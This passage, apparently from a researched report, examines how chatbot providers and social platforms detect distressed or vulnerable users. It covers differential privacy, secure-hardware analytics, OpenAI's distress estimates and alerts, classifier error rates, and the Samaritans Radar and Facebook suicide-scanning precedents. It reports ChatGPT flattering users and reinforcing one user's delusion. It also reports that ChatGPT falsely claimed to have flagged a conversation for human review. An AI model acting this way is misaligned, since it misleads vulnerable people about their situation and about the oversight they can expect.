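Liu and colleagues leave user-level privacy to future work. Razeghi achieves it by adding up each user's contributions and scaling down any total above a fixed limit. The noise then has to be large enough to hide a total as large as that limit.

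If the invented service set the limit at one conversation per person, it would need no extra noise. But the homebound group's share of the data would fall from 0.8% to 0.2%, the same as its share of users. The provider would no longer see that these people use the service four times as much as others, one of the main signs that they are highly exposed.

If the service set the limit at 40 conversations, it would keep most of that signal but need 40 times the noise. The standard deviation for a single large count would rise from 1.4 to 57, which is still tiny beside the group's 800,000 conversations. But that much noise would make Urania's keyword counts useless. Each conversation can contribute five keywords, so the noise is already about 7 at an epsilon of 1, and it would rise to about 280. Liu and colleagues aimed for an average of about 150 conversations per cluster in the simplified Clio,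 and in a cluster of that size the noise would be larger than any keyword count could be.

Another option is to count people instead of conversations. Software could count the users who had at least 40 conversations in the week and mentioned being housebound, then publish the total with random noise added. One person can change that total by at most 1, so the noise can be small, and the check still takes heavy use into account. But the provider must decide in advance what to look for, and the system still has to label every account before counting.

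### Adding noise on the user's device

In all of these methods, the provider holds the real data and adds noise before publishing, which doesn't protect users from the provider itself. The alternative is to add the noise on the user's own device, so the provider never receives a reliable answer from any individual user.

The simplest way to do this is *randomised response*. Suppose each device in the invented service stores whether its owner is homebound and chronically ill. At an epsilon of 1, it sends the true answer with 73% probability and the opposite answer with 27%. The provider expects about 2,689,400 devices to send a yes even if nobody is in the group. With 20,000 people in the group, it expects about 2,698,700. It can estimate the group's size from the difference.

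That estimate has a standard error of about 3,000 people. A group of 20,000 is more than six times that, so the provider could be confident that the group exists. The 1,000 members who come to serious harm would be too few to distinguish from the noise, even if their devices could detect the harm. If the provider collected true answers and added the noise itself, the error would be about 1.4 people, and the provider could estimate both numbers accurately.

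In return, the provider gets no usable list, because only about 1 in 185 of the devices that send a yes would belong to someone in the group. A company that wanted to contact homebound users, or an insurer that obtained the data, would learn almost nothing about any individual. This holds for one answer per person. If devices sent fresh random answers every week, the privacy losses would add up as they do in Urania.

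The method also works poorly for chatbots, because most run on the provider's servers and need the real messages to reply. Adding noise on the device can protect facts that never leave it, but not conversations the provider already holds.

### Running the analysis in secure hardware

Google has tried to combine the accuracy of adding noise on a server with some of the protection of keeping data on the device. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes its system, which uses *trusted execution environments*, sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to see into. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in sealed hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. A language model then answers a question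 about each upload, and only noisy totals leave the hardware.

Google uses the system for Recorder, a Pixel phone app that transcribes speech. The system covers some of the transcripts from people who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, according to *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025). The model sorts these transcripts into categories such as reminders and business meetings.

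Outsiders can check much of this without Google's cooperation. The code for the privacy-critical parts is public, and anyone can build it and compare the result with the fingerprints in a public log. Phones upload data only if the key service and the list of permitted programs are in that log. An outsider can therefore confirm that the approved programs keep raw transcripts from Google's staff and add noise to every result, and can see what epsilon the programs use and how many times they may use each upload.

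Several things remain a matter of trust:

- The hardware has weaknesses. An observer may be able to learn something from the timing of a program, its use of memory or the size of the encrypted files. Cheu and colleagues say that their system does not yet prevent such leaks. It also assumes that Google and the chip maker are not working together.
- Outsiders can't verify that Google deletes the encrypted data on time.
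- The list of permitted programs doesn't fix the question that the language model answers. Google could change it from "What is this recording about?" to "Is this person housebound?" without weakening the guarantee for individuals. But the guarantee does not protect homebound people as a group from what the answer reveals about them.

Lagzdin and Ramage report a user-level epsilon of 1, but Cheu and colleagues explain that the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so protection for a whole person depends on scheduling the uploads correctly. The system also caps how much each upload can contribute. If the analyst doesn't choose a cap, the software sets it near the 83rd percentile, which cuts data from the largest contributors.

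*Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026), by two Google researchers, acknowledges that new weaknesses in sealed hardware turn up regularly and will probably continue to. It adds a second layer of encryption that lets a server total the phones' answers without decrypting any individual answer, even inside the hardware. This works for figures that a phone has already calculated, but it would not let a language model on the server read a conversation, because the model needs the decrypted text.

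Scale is another limit. In the talk *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon (2026) said the Recorder system can process about 100,000 inputs per batch, using a small model on ordinary processors. The invented service would need about 1,000 such batches for one week of conversations. Tandon listed private clustering like Urania's as future work.

A chatbot provider could use the same hardware to prove that a particular study of its users was private. However, Recorder's transcripts start out on people's phones, while most chatbot conversations are already on the provider's servers. The provider could prove what happened inside the sealed hardware, but not that nobody had analysed the ordinary copies on its servers.

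## ChatGPT: from estimating distress to alerting others about one user

OpenAI estimates how many ChatGPT users are in distress and sometimes alerts another person about one of them, but it did neither at the start of 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

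### How OpenAI came to look for distress

OpenAI's first warnings came from users. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that the new version flattered them absurdly. The company withdrew the update within days but went back to a March version with the same fault.

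OpenAI's usage figures had not shown that the flattery was a problem. In tests before the April release, people preferred the flattering version and were more likely to come back to it daily. Thumbs-up ratings of Claude have the same weakness.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In August, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI. Raine, a Californian teenager, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before taking his own life. By November, OpenAI was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

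### The October 2025 estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of trouble are among users. The last two columns of the table apply its percentages to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time and to the invented service.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, among 800 million | People, in the invented service |
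|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 | 7,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million | 15,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million | 15,000 |

Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows can't be added. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones.

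Most messages from users with signs of psychosis or mania probably look ordinary. If these users send an average number of messages, only about one in seven of their messages shows those signs, and the proportion is lower if they send more than average.

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That range covers everyone who might be susceptible, whereas OpenAI counted people who showed signs in a single week, so both figures could be right. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Santa Clara University, also warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

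OpenAI published the estimates alongside an update to ChatGPT's default model. The company had worked with more than 170 clinicians on how the model should respond to people in distress, and it estimated that unsatisfactory responses had fallen by 65–80%. The update helped users whom the company had never identified. Which responses count as unsatisfactory is somewhat uncertain, since clinicians rating the same response agreed only 71–77% of the time.

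OpenAI also warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the results significantly. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Using one classifier for a list and for a count

The same problem affects a search for homebound users. Suppose the invented service has a classifier that catches 80% of its 20,000 homebound, chronically ill users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 115,800 people, of whom 16,000 would be in the group. Its positive predictive value would be 13.8%, so about six of every seven flagged users would be flagged wrongly. For half of the flagged users to be in the group, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.16%.

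The same output can still give the right group size. The provider knows that 1.158% of its users were flagged, and that 1% would have been flagged even if the group did not exist. It can therefore correct for the classifier's known errors:

> share in the group = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share caught − false positive rate)
>
> (0.01158 − 0.01) ÷ (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.00158 ÷ 0.79 = 0.002, or 0.2%

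This is 20,000 people, the correct answer. The provider does not need to know which of the flagged people belong to the group.

However, the correction works only if the provider knows the false positive rate very precisely. In the next table, the provider always assumes a rate of 1%, but the true rate varies.

| True false positive rate | People flagged | Share of them in the group | Estimated group size |
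|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 95,840 | 16.7% | −5,300 |
| 1.0% | 115,800 | 13.8% | 20,000 |
| 1.2% | 135,760 | 11.8% | 45,300 |

The list is about equally poor in all three rows, but the estimate ranges from an impossible negative number to more than twice the true size. The estimate varies this much because the group is so small that even a slight change in the number of false positives can be larger than the group itself.

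To measure the false positive rate precisely enough for a standard error of 2,000 people in the final estimate, the provider would have to test the classifier on about 400,000 people known to be outside the group. It could instead check a random 1,000 of the flagged accounts. If 138 of them belonged to the group, and the provider already knew that the classifier catches 80% of the group, it could estimate the group's size with a standard error of about 1,600. But someone would have to read the 1,000 users' conversations or ask them about their health, so even an aggregate count may depend on looking closely at some individuals.

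Changes over time are easier to measure than totals. If the number of flagged users rose by 7,900 from one month to the next, the group would have grown by about 10,000, and a constant error in the assumed false positive rate would hardly affect that result. But the error might not stay constant, because people's language, the chatbot and the classifier all change. OpenAI says its future figures may not be directly comparable with those from October 2025.

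OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate with its estimates, so outsiders can't correct them for false positives. If its system wrongly flagged just 0.07% of users for psychosis or mania, those errors alone could account for the entire published figure. The estimates are good evidence that OpenAI found many worrying conversations, but weaker evidence of how many people were ill.

### From counts to alerts

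Since autumn 2025, OpenAI has added several measures that concern one user at a time. The table shows where they stood in late 2026.

| Measure | Trigger | Who learns about it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety summaries | Earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or violence | No outside person; ChatGPT replies more carefully | Announced in May 2026 |
| Parental alerts | Signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account | A parent | Available since September 2025 and since expanded |
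| Trusted Contact | A serious self-harm concern about an adult who has opted in | A person the user chose | Rollout began in May 2026 |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk to other people | The police | More than 200 referrals from July to September 2026 |

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes **safety summaries**, which are short notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a dangerous situation. A model writes the notes, and the system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. The notes help because a method that reads one conversation at a time could treat a question about medicine doses as harmless, even if the same person wrote about suicide the day before.

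In OpenAI's tests on hard cases spread over several conversations, the notes improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistaken note would probably make ChatGPT too cautious for a while, which is less harmful than mistakenly calling a relative.

**Parental alerts** require a parent and a teenager to link their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents can't read the teenager's conversations, and they receive an alert only when software and trained human reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. OpenAI has since announced alerts about eating disorders. In July 2026 it began telling parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's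 *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

**Trusted Contact** is the equivalent for adults, and it is voluntary. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
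3. A small team of trained people reviews the case, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no quotations or transcripts.

This design avoids some of the dangers of protective profiling because the user decides in advance whether to take part and who may be told. Someone with an abusive partner can choose a sister instead. But the person who most needs help may have nobody to name. Trusted Contact would offer very little to the Claude users in the study by Sharma and colleagues who described the AI as their only outlet.

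None of these measures was built to find people in medical danger, so a homebound user who gets a wrong answer about medicines would not set off an alert.

Police referral has the narrowest trigger. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI said that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not referring cases of self-harm, given the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Its April 2026 description of police referral still covers only harm to others. OpenAI says that people review flagged conversations before it acts because software may detect a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent.

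### Tests of the alerts

The most detailed outside test is the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026 by the Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it tests. Its testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts, then explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. None of these new accounts triggered an alert. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

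The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. Waiting for a history would reduce false alarms, but it would miss a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night they need help. The testers could see only whether an alert arrived, so when none did, they could not tell whether the software had failed to flag the conversations or human reviewers had dismissed them.

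A second test agreed with the institute's result on alerts. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes an investigation in which a nonprofit group posed as children in crisis. ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. The group is not neutral, because it says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

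Neither test measured false alarms. A system that rarely sends alerts might still have a good positive predictive value, so parents who receive an alert might be right to take it seriously. But other parents could mistake the lack of an alert for a sign that their child is safe.

The institute also tested *age prediction*, the closest thing in ChatGPT to finding a vulnerable group from patterns of use. A model estimates whether someone is under 18 from their account's age, times of activity, usage patterns, conversation topics and stated age. In repeated tests over many days, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

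An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement of new teen protections did not include the number of people placed in the teenage version by mistake. A provider that tried to predict who was homebound would have an additional problem, because no simple document proves that someone can leave the house.

### A signal that nobody acted on

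Even an accurate classifier is useless if nobody acts on its flags. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brooks spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT, which encouraged the delusion for around three weeks.

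With Brooks's permission, Adler analysed the transcripts using the open-source classifiers from OpenAI's research with MIT. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages from ChatGPT, more than 85% showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

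The evidence comes from one conversation, which Adler chose because he already knew it had gone badly. It shows that the classifiers would have flagged Brooks's case, but not how many harmless conversations they would also flag. For example, ChatGPT might agree almost as often with someone planning a birthday party.

Still, these two classifiers have an advantage over those that look for illness or loneliness, because they examine what the chatbot writes. If ChatGPT agrees with someone in 170 of 200 messages, OpenAI can treat that as a fault in its product. It could switch the conversation to another model or, as Adler recommends, gently encourage the user to start a new chat, without deciding whether the person is mentally ill.

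Brooks also reported the problem himself, which should have made detection unnecessary. ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation for human review, although it couldn't do that. He then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about serious psychological harm. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes their personal reply, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Further messages brought more generic advice. A provider that wants to help vulnerable users with little surveillance could start by answering users who ask for it.

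OpenAI may also have too few people to read what its software finds. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages.

If reviewers at the invented service needed ten minutes for each of the 115,800 flagged users, checking them all would take 19,300 hours, or a week's work for more than 480 full-time staff. With fewer reviewers, the provider would have to raise the threshold for a flag, accept long delays or let software act alone. Raising the threshold would miss more people in trouble, and letting software act alone would remove the human review that catches most of its mistakes.

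### Tumbler Ridge and pressure to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June and banned it. The company had not told the police. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, the flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

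OpenAI's staff had considered a referral. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated what to do. The company decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", and contacted the police only after the attack.

After the ban, she kept using ChatGPT through other accounts. Banning is also a poor way to protect vulnerable people, because it cuts off those who depend on the service without giving them other help.

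OpenAI then changed its position, and by 26 February it was saying that under its newer rules it would have referred the case to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). In April, OpenAI described its criteria as flexible, because someone may be dangerous without explicitly discussing a target, a method and a time.

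In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). A month later, the company announced that it had made more than 200 police referrals in three months. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Without earlier figures or outcomes, nobody outside the company can tell whether referrals have increased or how many concerned a real danger.

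OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with updates every six months. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and may temporarily pause accounts where this happens repeatedly.

To judge fairly whether Tumbler Ridge was the obvious failure it seems in hindsight, we would also have to consider the other accounts that seemed equally alarming in June 2025 and led to nothing. Suppose 10 of the invented service's 10 million users are planning an attack. Software flags nine of them and about 1,000 other users (0.01%). Human reviewers then decide which cases to send to the police.

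| Reviewers' approach | Attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Cautious about missing anyone | 8 | 100 | 7% |

The second approach catches two more attackers but also reports 90 more people who weren't planning an attack. Many people would accept that tradeoff to prevent mass shootings. It would be harder to defend if the harm were less serious, or if police visits often went badly.

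Police visits can be deadly for someone in a mental health crisis. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old man with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders who became convinced that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside its software. In April 2025, his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. He had told ChatGPT that day that he planned to "spill blood", so his case supports both earlier detection and caution about sending the police.

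A company under public pressure has more reason to worry about missing an attacker than about reporting someone by mistake. A missed attacker may lead to a lawsuit and worldwide news coverage, whereas someone the police visit unnecessarily may never learn why. Detection creates this pressure because the company can no longer say it didn't know. If OpenAI had not been scanning for violence in 2025, British Columbia could have accused it of failing to look, but not of keeping quiet about an account it had already flagged.

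A provider that kept a list of homebound, chronically ill users could face the same pressure, even if it created the list only to improve medical answers. If someone on the list died alone, the family could ask why the company had never contacted anyone. The provider would then have reason to start sending alerts, even though most people on the list might not be homebound. An aggregate count creates less of this pressure because the provider can't tell from it whom to contact.

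### Project Lily: human reading for another purpose

OpenAI also has people read conversations for reasons unrelated to the user's safety. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real prompts, sometimes as part of whole conversations, and rate ChatGPT's replies. The ratings are meant to improve the model, partly by making it less sycophantic. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models, so people at Anthropic may read conversations even though nobody reads them in Clio's research runs.

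The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, though it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. A homebound user who mentions a rare disease, a small town and a clinic's name could be recognisable without a username. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably have no idea people are reading their chats.

Project Lily weakens any claim that these conversations are too private for people to read at all. If contractors may read them to improve the product, privacy alone is less of a reason to object to a small, carefully controlled check of whether a classifier works. The project doesn't contradict OpenAI's privacy argument against referring self-harm to the police, because a contractor who rates a reply without seeing a username can't easily send officers to the user's home.

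## Samaritans Radar and Facebook's suicide-risk scanning

ChatGPT's alerts are too new for anyone to know whether they save lives. Two systems that searched online posts for signs of suicidal distress have longer records. Samaritans Radar, launched by a British suicide-prevention charity, lasted nine days in 2014. Facebook began scanning posts in 2017, and its parent company, Meta, still does.

### Radar's nine days

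Samaritans launched Radar, a free web app for Twitter, on 29 October 2014 (Samaritans, 2014). It searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for words and phrases that suggested distress. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and asked whether they were worried. Subscribers who said yes got advice on how to offer support. The charity wanted to give people a second chance to notice a friend's tweet they might have missed.

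In its later account, Samaritans traces the idea for Radar to a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of tweets from people judged to be at risk and suicide rates. Radar used this population-level finding to try to detect individuals at risk, but such an association can hold even if a single tweet reveals little about its author.

Some of the strongest objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter to talk to others in the same position, often in the phrases that Radar searched for. The app felt like surveillance to many of them, according to Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch*, and it gave strangers a chance to interrupt with uninformed advice. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* reports that some people thought it made those with mental health issues feel more vulnerable. Critics also feared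 that people would censor their own tweets, and that a bully could sign up to learn when a victim was struggling.

Samaritans did not notify the people Radar monitored or ask for their consent. Those people could opt out by sending the charity a direct message on Twitter (ITPro, *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*), but only if they knew the app existed. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015. It also deleted the data.

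### Why public tweets were still personal data

Samaritans had argued that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. It also denied being the *data controller*, the organisation legally responsible for how personal data are used. As a fallback, it argued that the law allowed the processing in order to protect people's vital interests. Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), a post on a data protection blog, replied that this defence covers only *necessary* processing, and questioned how Radar could be necessary.

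The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, rejected the charity's main arguments in a letter that December. The blog Information Rights and Wrongs obtained the letter through a freedom of information request and printed it in full in *ICO* (2015). The regulator concluded that Samaritans was a data controller and that Radar was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law. The app stored the identifiers of Twitter users and the people they followed, every flagged tweet, and a count of flags for each person followed. Some of the tweets very probably contained information about people's mental health, which the law treated as sensitive.

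The regulator also pointed out that an alert from Samaritans carries more weight than the original tweet. Someone who complains to followers about a terrible week doesn't expect a suicide charity to email one of them about it. Posting the complaint publicly doesn't mean they agreed to let software assess their mental health from it.

Accuracy was another problem. The letter cites media reports that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. Samaritans had tested Radar on a large number of people, but most had some connection to the project and many wanted it to succeed. The 4% figure is uncertain, but at that rate, if the invented chatbot service found all 15,000 users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, it would send 375,000 alerts, 360,000 of them mistaken.

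The regulator knew of no complaints indicating that Radar had caused anyone damage or distress in the short time it was running. The case against the app therefore rested on its design and on fears about what it would do. Samaritans also had no evidence that it had helped anyone.

### How Facebook found suicidal posts

Facebook expanded its suicide prevention work after several people broadcast their suicides on its live video service. Users could already report worrying posts, but many suicidal posts were reported too late or not at all. The company first tried searching for keywords, but people use the same words in very different ways (Facebook, 2018). For example, a student who isn't suicidal might write that homework makes them want to kill themselves.

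The engineers then trained a classifier on posts that users had reported and the decisions of Facebook's reviewers. *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018) attributes the main improvement to a better set of harmless examples. The team used posts that had worried another user but that a reviewer had judged not to show a person at risk, rather than all ordinary posts. This set included many jokes about homework, so the software learned to distinguish them from real distress.

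The 2018 system worked in four steps:

1. Software broke each post into short chunks of text. Chunks that had appeared more often in suicidal posts raised the score, and chunks more typical of harmless posts lowered it. A neural network also scored the text.
2. Other classifiers scored the comments. "Tell me where you are" suggested more urgent danger than "I'm here for you".
3. A further model combined these scores with details such as the time and day. If the total was high enough, the post went to a trained reviewer.
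4. The reviewer could show the person helpline numbers and suggest contacting a friend. If someone seemed to be in imminent danger, a specialised team could ask the police or another emergency service to visit them. Facebook calls this a wellness check.

Facebook's engineers describe reports from friends and family, and the comments on the reported posts, as their strongest signal of suicide risk. A chatbot provider has neither, because nobody else takes part in the conversation. The signal would also be weak for an isolated Facebook user whose posts get no replies.

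Marks points out in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* that Facebook had no medical records and so could not train its software on actual suicides. Trained instead on reviewers' decisions, the software may have learned to predict what users and reviewers *think* a suicidal person sounds like. If they tended to overlook people who write calmly, the software probably would too.

Even perfect detection of suicidal thoughts would not predict who will attempt suicide. Marks cites estimates that 9.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and about 1.4 million attempted it. Software that identified everyone who seriously considered suicide would flag about seven people for each one who attempted it.

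### What the published counts leave out

*Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) reported in November 2017 that Facebook's detection software had led to more than 100 wellness checks in a month. In September 2018, Card put the total at over 1,000. Two months later, a Facebook executive said there had been 3,500 in the past year, or about ten a day, according to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). The last two figures are hard to reconcile unless the September figure was out of date or the number of checks rose very steeply.

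These figures show how often Facebook asked for a visit, but not how often the person was in danger or whether the visit helped. The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018) reports that the company did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police, for privacy reasons. A spokeswoman gave Marks a different explanation, that first responders usually keep the outcomes confidential. Either way, Facebook could not have known how many of the 3,500 were in need, although Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described them as people "who needed help".

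The New York Times obtained four police reports:

- In South Carolina, Facebook gave the police the location of a man who was broadcasting a suicide attempt. Two other callers had been unable to say where he was. Officers found him and took him to hospital.
- In Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after the police had first heard about a man who was broadcasting his suicide. He was already dead.
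- In Georgia, officers had found a teenager before Facebook called. She survived.
- In Ohio, a woman had written that she intended to kill herself when she got home. She told the police officer that she had no suicidal thoughts, but he said she must go to hospital, voluntarily or in custody.

Facebook clearly helped in the first case and was too late in the next two. The Ohio case is harder to judge, because people who intend to kill themselves may deny it. Four reports are too few to show how often the calls helped, and some may have started with a user's report rather than the software.

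### A different system in Europe

Facebook excluded the European Union when it began expanding the software beyond the United States in 2017. Rosen cited "sensitivities" and declined to discuss them, according to Fortune (2017). The New York Times later attributed the decision to data protection laws that restrict the collection of health information.

In November 2020, the company introduced part of the system in the EU for Facebook and Instagram. *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (Mosseri, 2020) explains that the software could look for posts that probably broke the rules on suicide and self-harm. It could stop Instagram from recommending these posts and delete those it rated very likely to break the rules, but it could not send them to a human reviewer. In the EU, a post could reach a reviewer only if a user reported it, according to The Independent's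 *Instagram adds new self-harm tools that can automatically detect dangerous content*.

Under this arrangement, the software could not prompt the company's staff to examine a person's apparent mental state, but it could hide or delete a distressed person's post without alerting anyone who might help. On Meta's *Suicide prevention* page, the head of an American suicide prevention charity warns that deleting a post in which someone shares their pain can mean missing a chance to save their life.

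Meta introduced the full system in Britain in April 2022, after discussions with the country's health department and data protection regulator. That left the EU as the only place where the software could not send posts to reviewers. On its current page, Meta says only that it uses the technology to get help to people "in many countries". The page gives no figures for visits, accuracy or outcomes.

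Meta has also begun alerting parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager repeatedly tries to search for suicide or self-harm within a short time. *As Meta battles addiction claims in court* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Instagram announced the alerts in February 2026. A rule about repeated searches is easier to explain to a family than a score from several classifiers, although a student researching an essay could also trigger it.

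### Who received the alert, and who could refuse

Radar and Facebook made different choices about whom to tell, but neither asked the people it monitored for specific consent.

| | Samaritans Radar | Facebook's system in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who received the alert | Any subscriber who followed the person | Facebook's reviewers, and sometimes the police |
| Human check before anyone outside was told | No | Yes |
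| Whether the person knew | No notice | No individual notice of the scoring |
| Way to opt out | A message to the charity | Not posting, or deleting the account |
| Whether anyone measured the benefit | No | No published measurement |

Radar let the person who wanted to monitor someone decide whether to do so, whereas ChatGPT's Trusted Contact leaves that decision to the person at risk. Facebook's reviewers removed some of the false alarms that Radar would have sent straight to a follower, but Facebook could also do something much more drastic than send an email.

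Like Alex Taylor, John Albers died after a call to the police about someone in crisis. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* reports that police shot Albers, a high school student, in January 2018 when they responded to a call that he had threatened to kill himself during a video chat. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* cites a count of 1,362 people with mental health issues killed by American police between 2015 and August 2020, or 23% of all police killings in that period. Both are reasons to examine the outcomes of Facebook wellness checks, but neither shows how dangerous those checks are, because Facebook played no part in the Albers case and the count covers every kind of police encounter.

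A mistaken label can also do harm without a police visit. Marks warns that doctors may withhold opioids from a patient whom software has labeled a suicide risk, even if the patient needs them for chronic pain. People with long illnesses are particularly at risk, but only if the label reaches their doctor.

### Facebook's ethical case and its critics

In *Ethics and artificial intelligence*, Facebook staff Pawson, Muriello and colleagues (2018) argue that hearing from people who care is one of the best ways to prevent suicide, and that Facebook is uniquely placed to help because it supports people's networks and friendships. They describe how the company moved from handling users' reports to ranking them by urgency, and then to searching for posts that nobody had reported. They treat the ethical questions as a matter of balancing competing values in product decisions.

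In *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, the philosophers Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) accept that Facebook may be able to help but question whether it should run the system on its own. They imagine a bridge maintenance company whose cameras sometimes show people about to jump. They argue that the company must call the emergency services if it sees someone, but has no duty to watch the bridge constantly for them. If the owner installs better cameras and sets out to rescue people himself, he may know too little about rescue work and intrude on people's privacy. They think he should offer his cameras and knowledge to the public services instead.

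By the same reasoning, Halsband and Heinrichs argue that Facebook should let independent experts evaluate its algorithms, and that its reviewers should be bound by confidentiality like medical staff. Facebook would not have to publish the software, because regulators could examine it privately, as they do with new medicines. This answers part of Facebook's objection to openness, that people could use the details to "play games with the system". Outsiders could also check whether the software makes more mistakes about minorities.

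According to CBS News, the psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett argued that the programme should meet the standards of clinical research, including informed consent and review by outside experts. Facebook denied that it was carrying out health screening. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, also rejected the comparison with medicine and called the demand for medical-style regulation "misguided and alarmist". But Facebook could publish its false positive rate without submitting to medical regulation.

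### Whether scanning prevented any deaths

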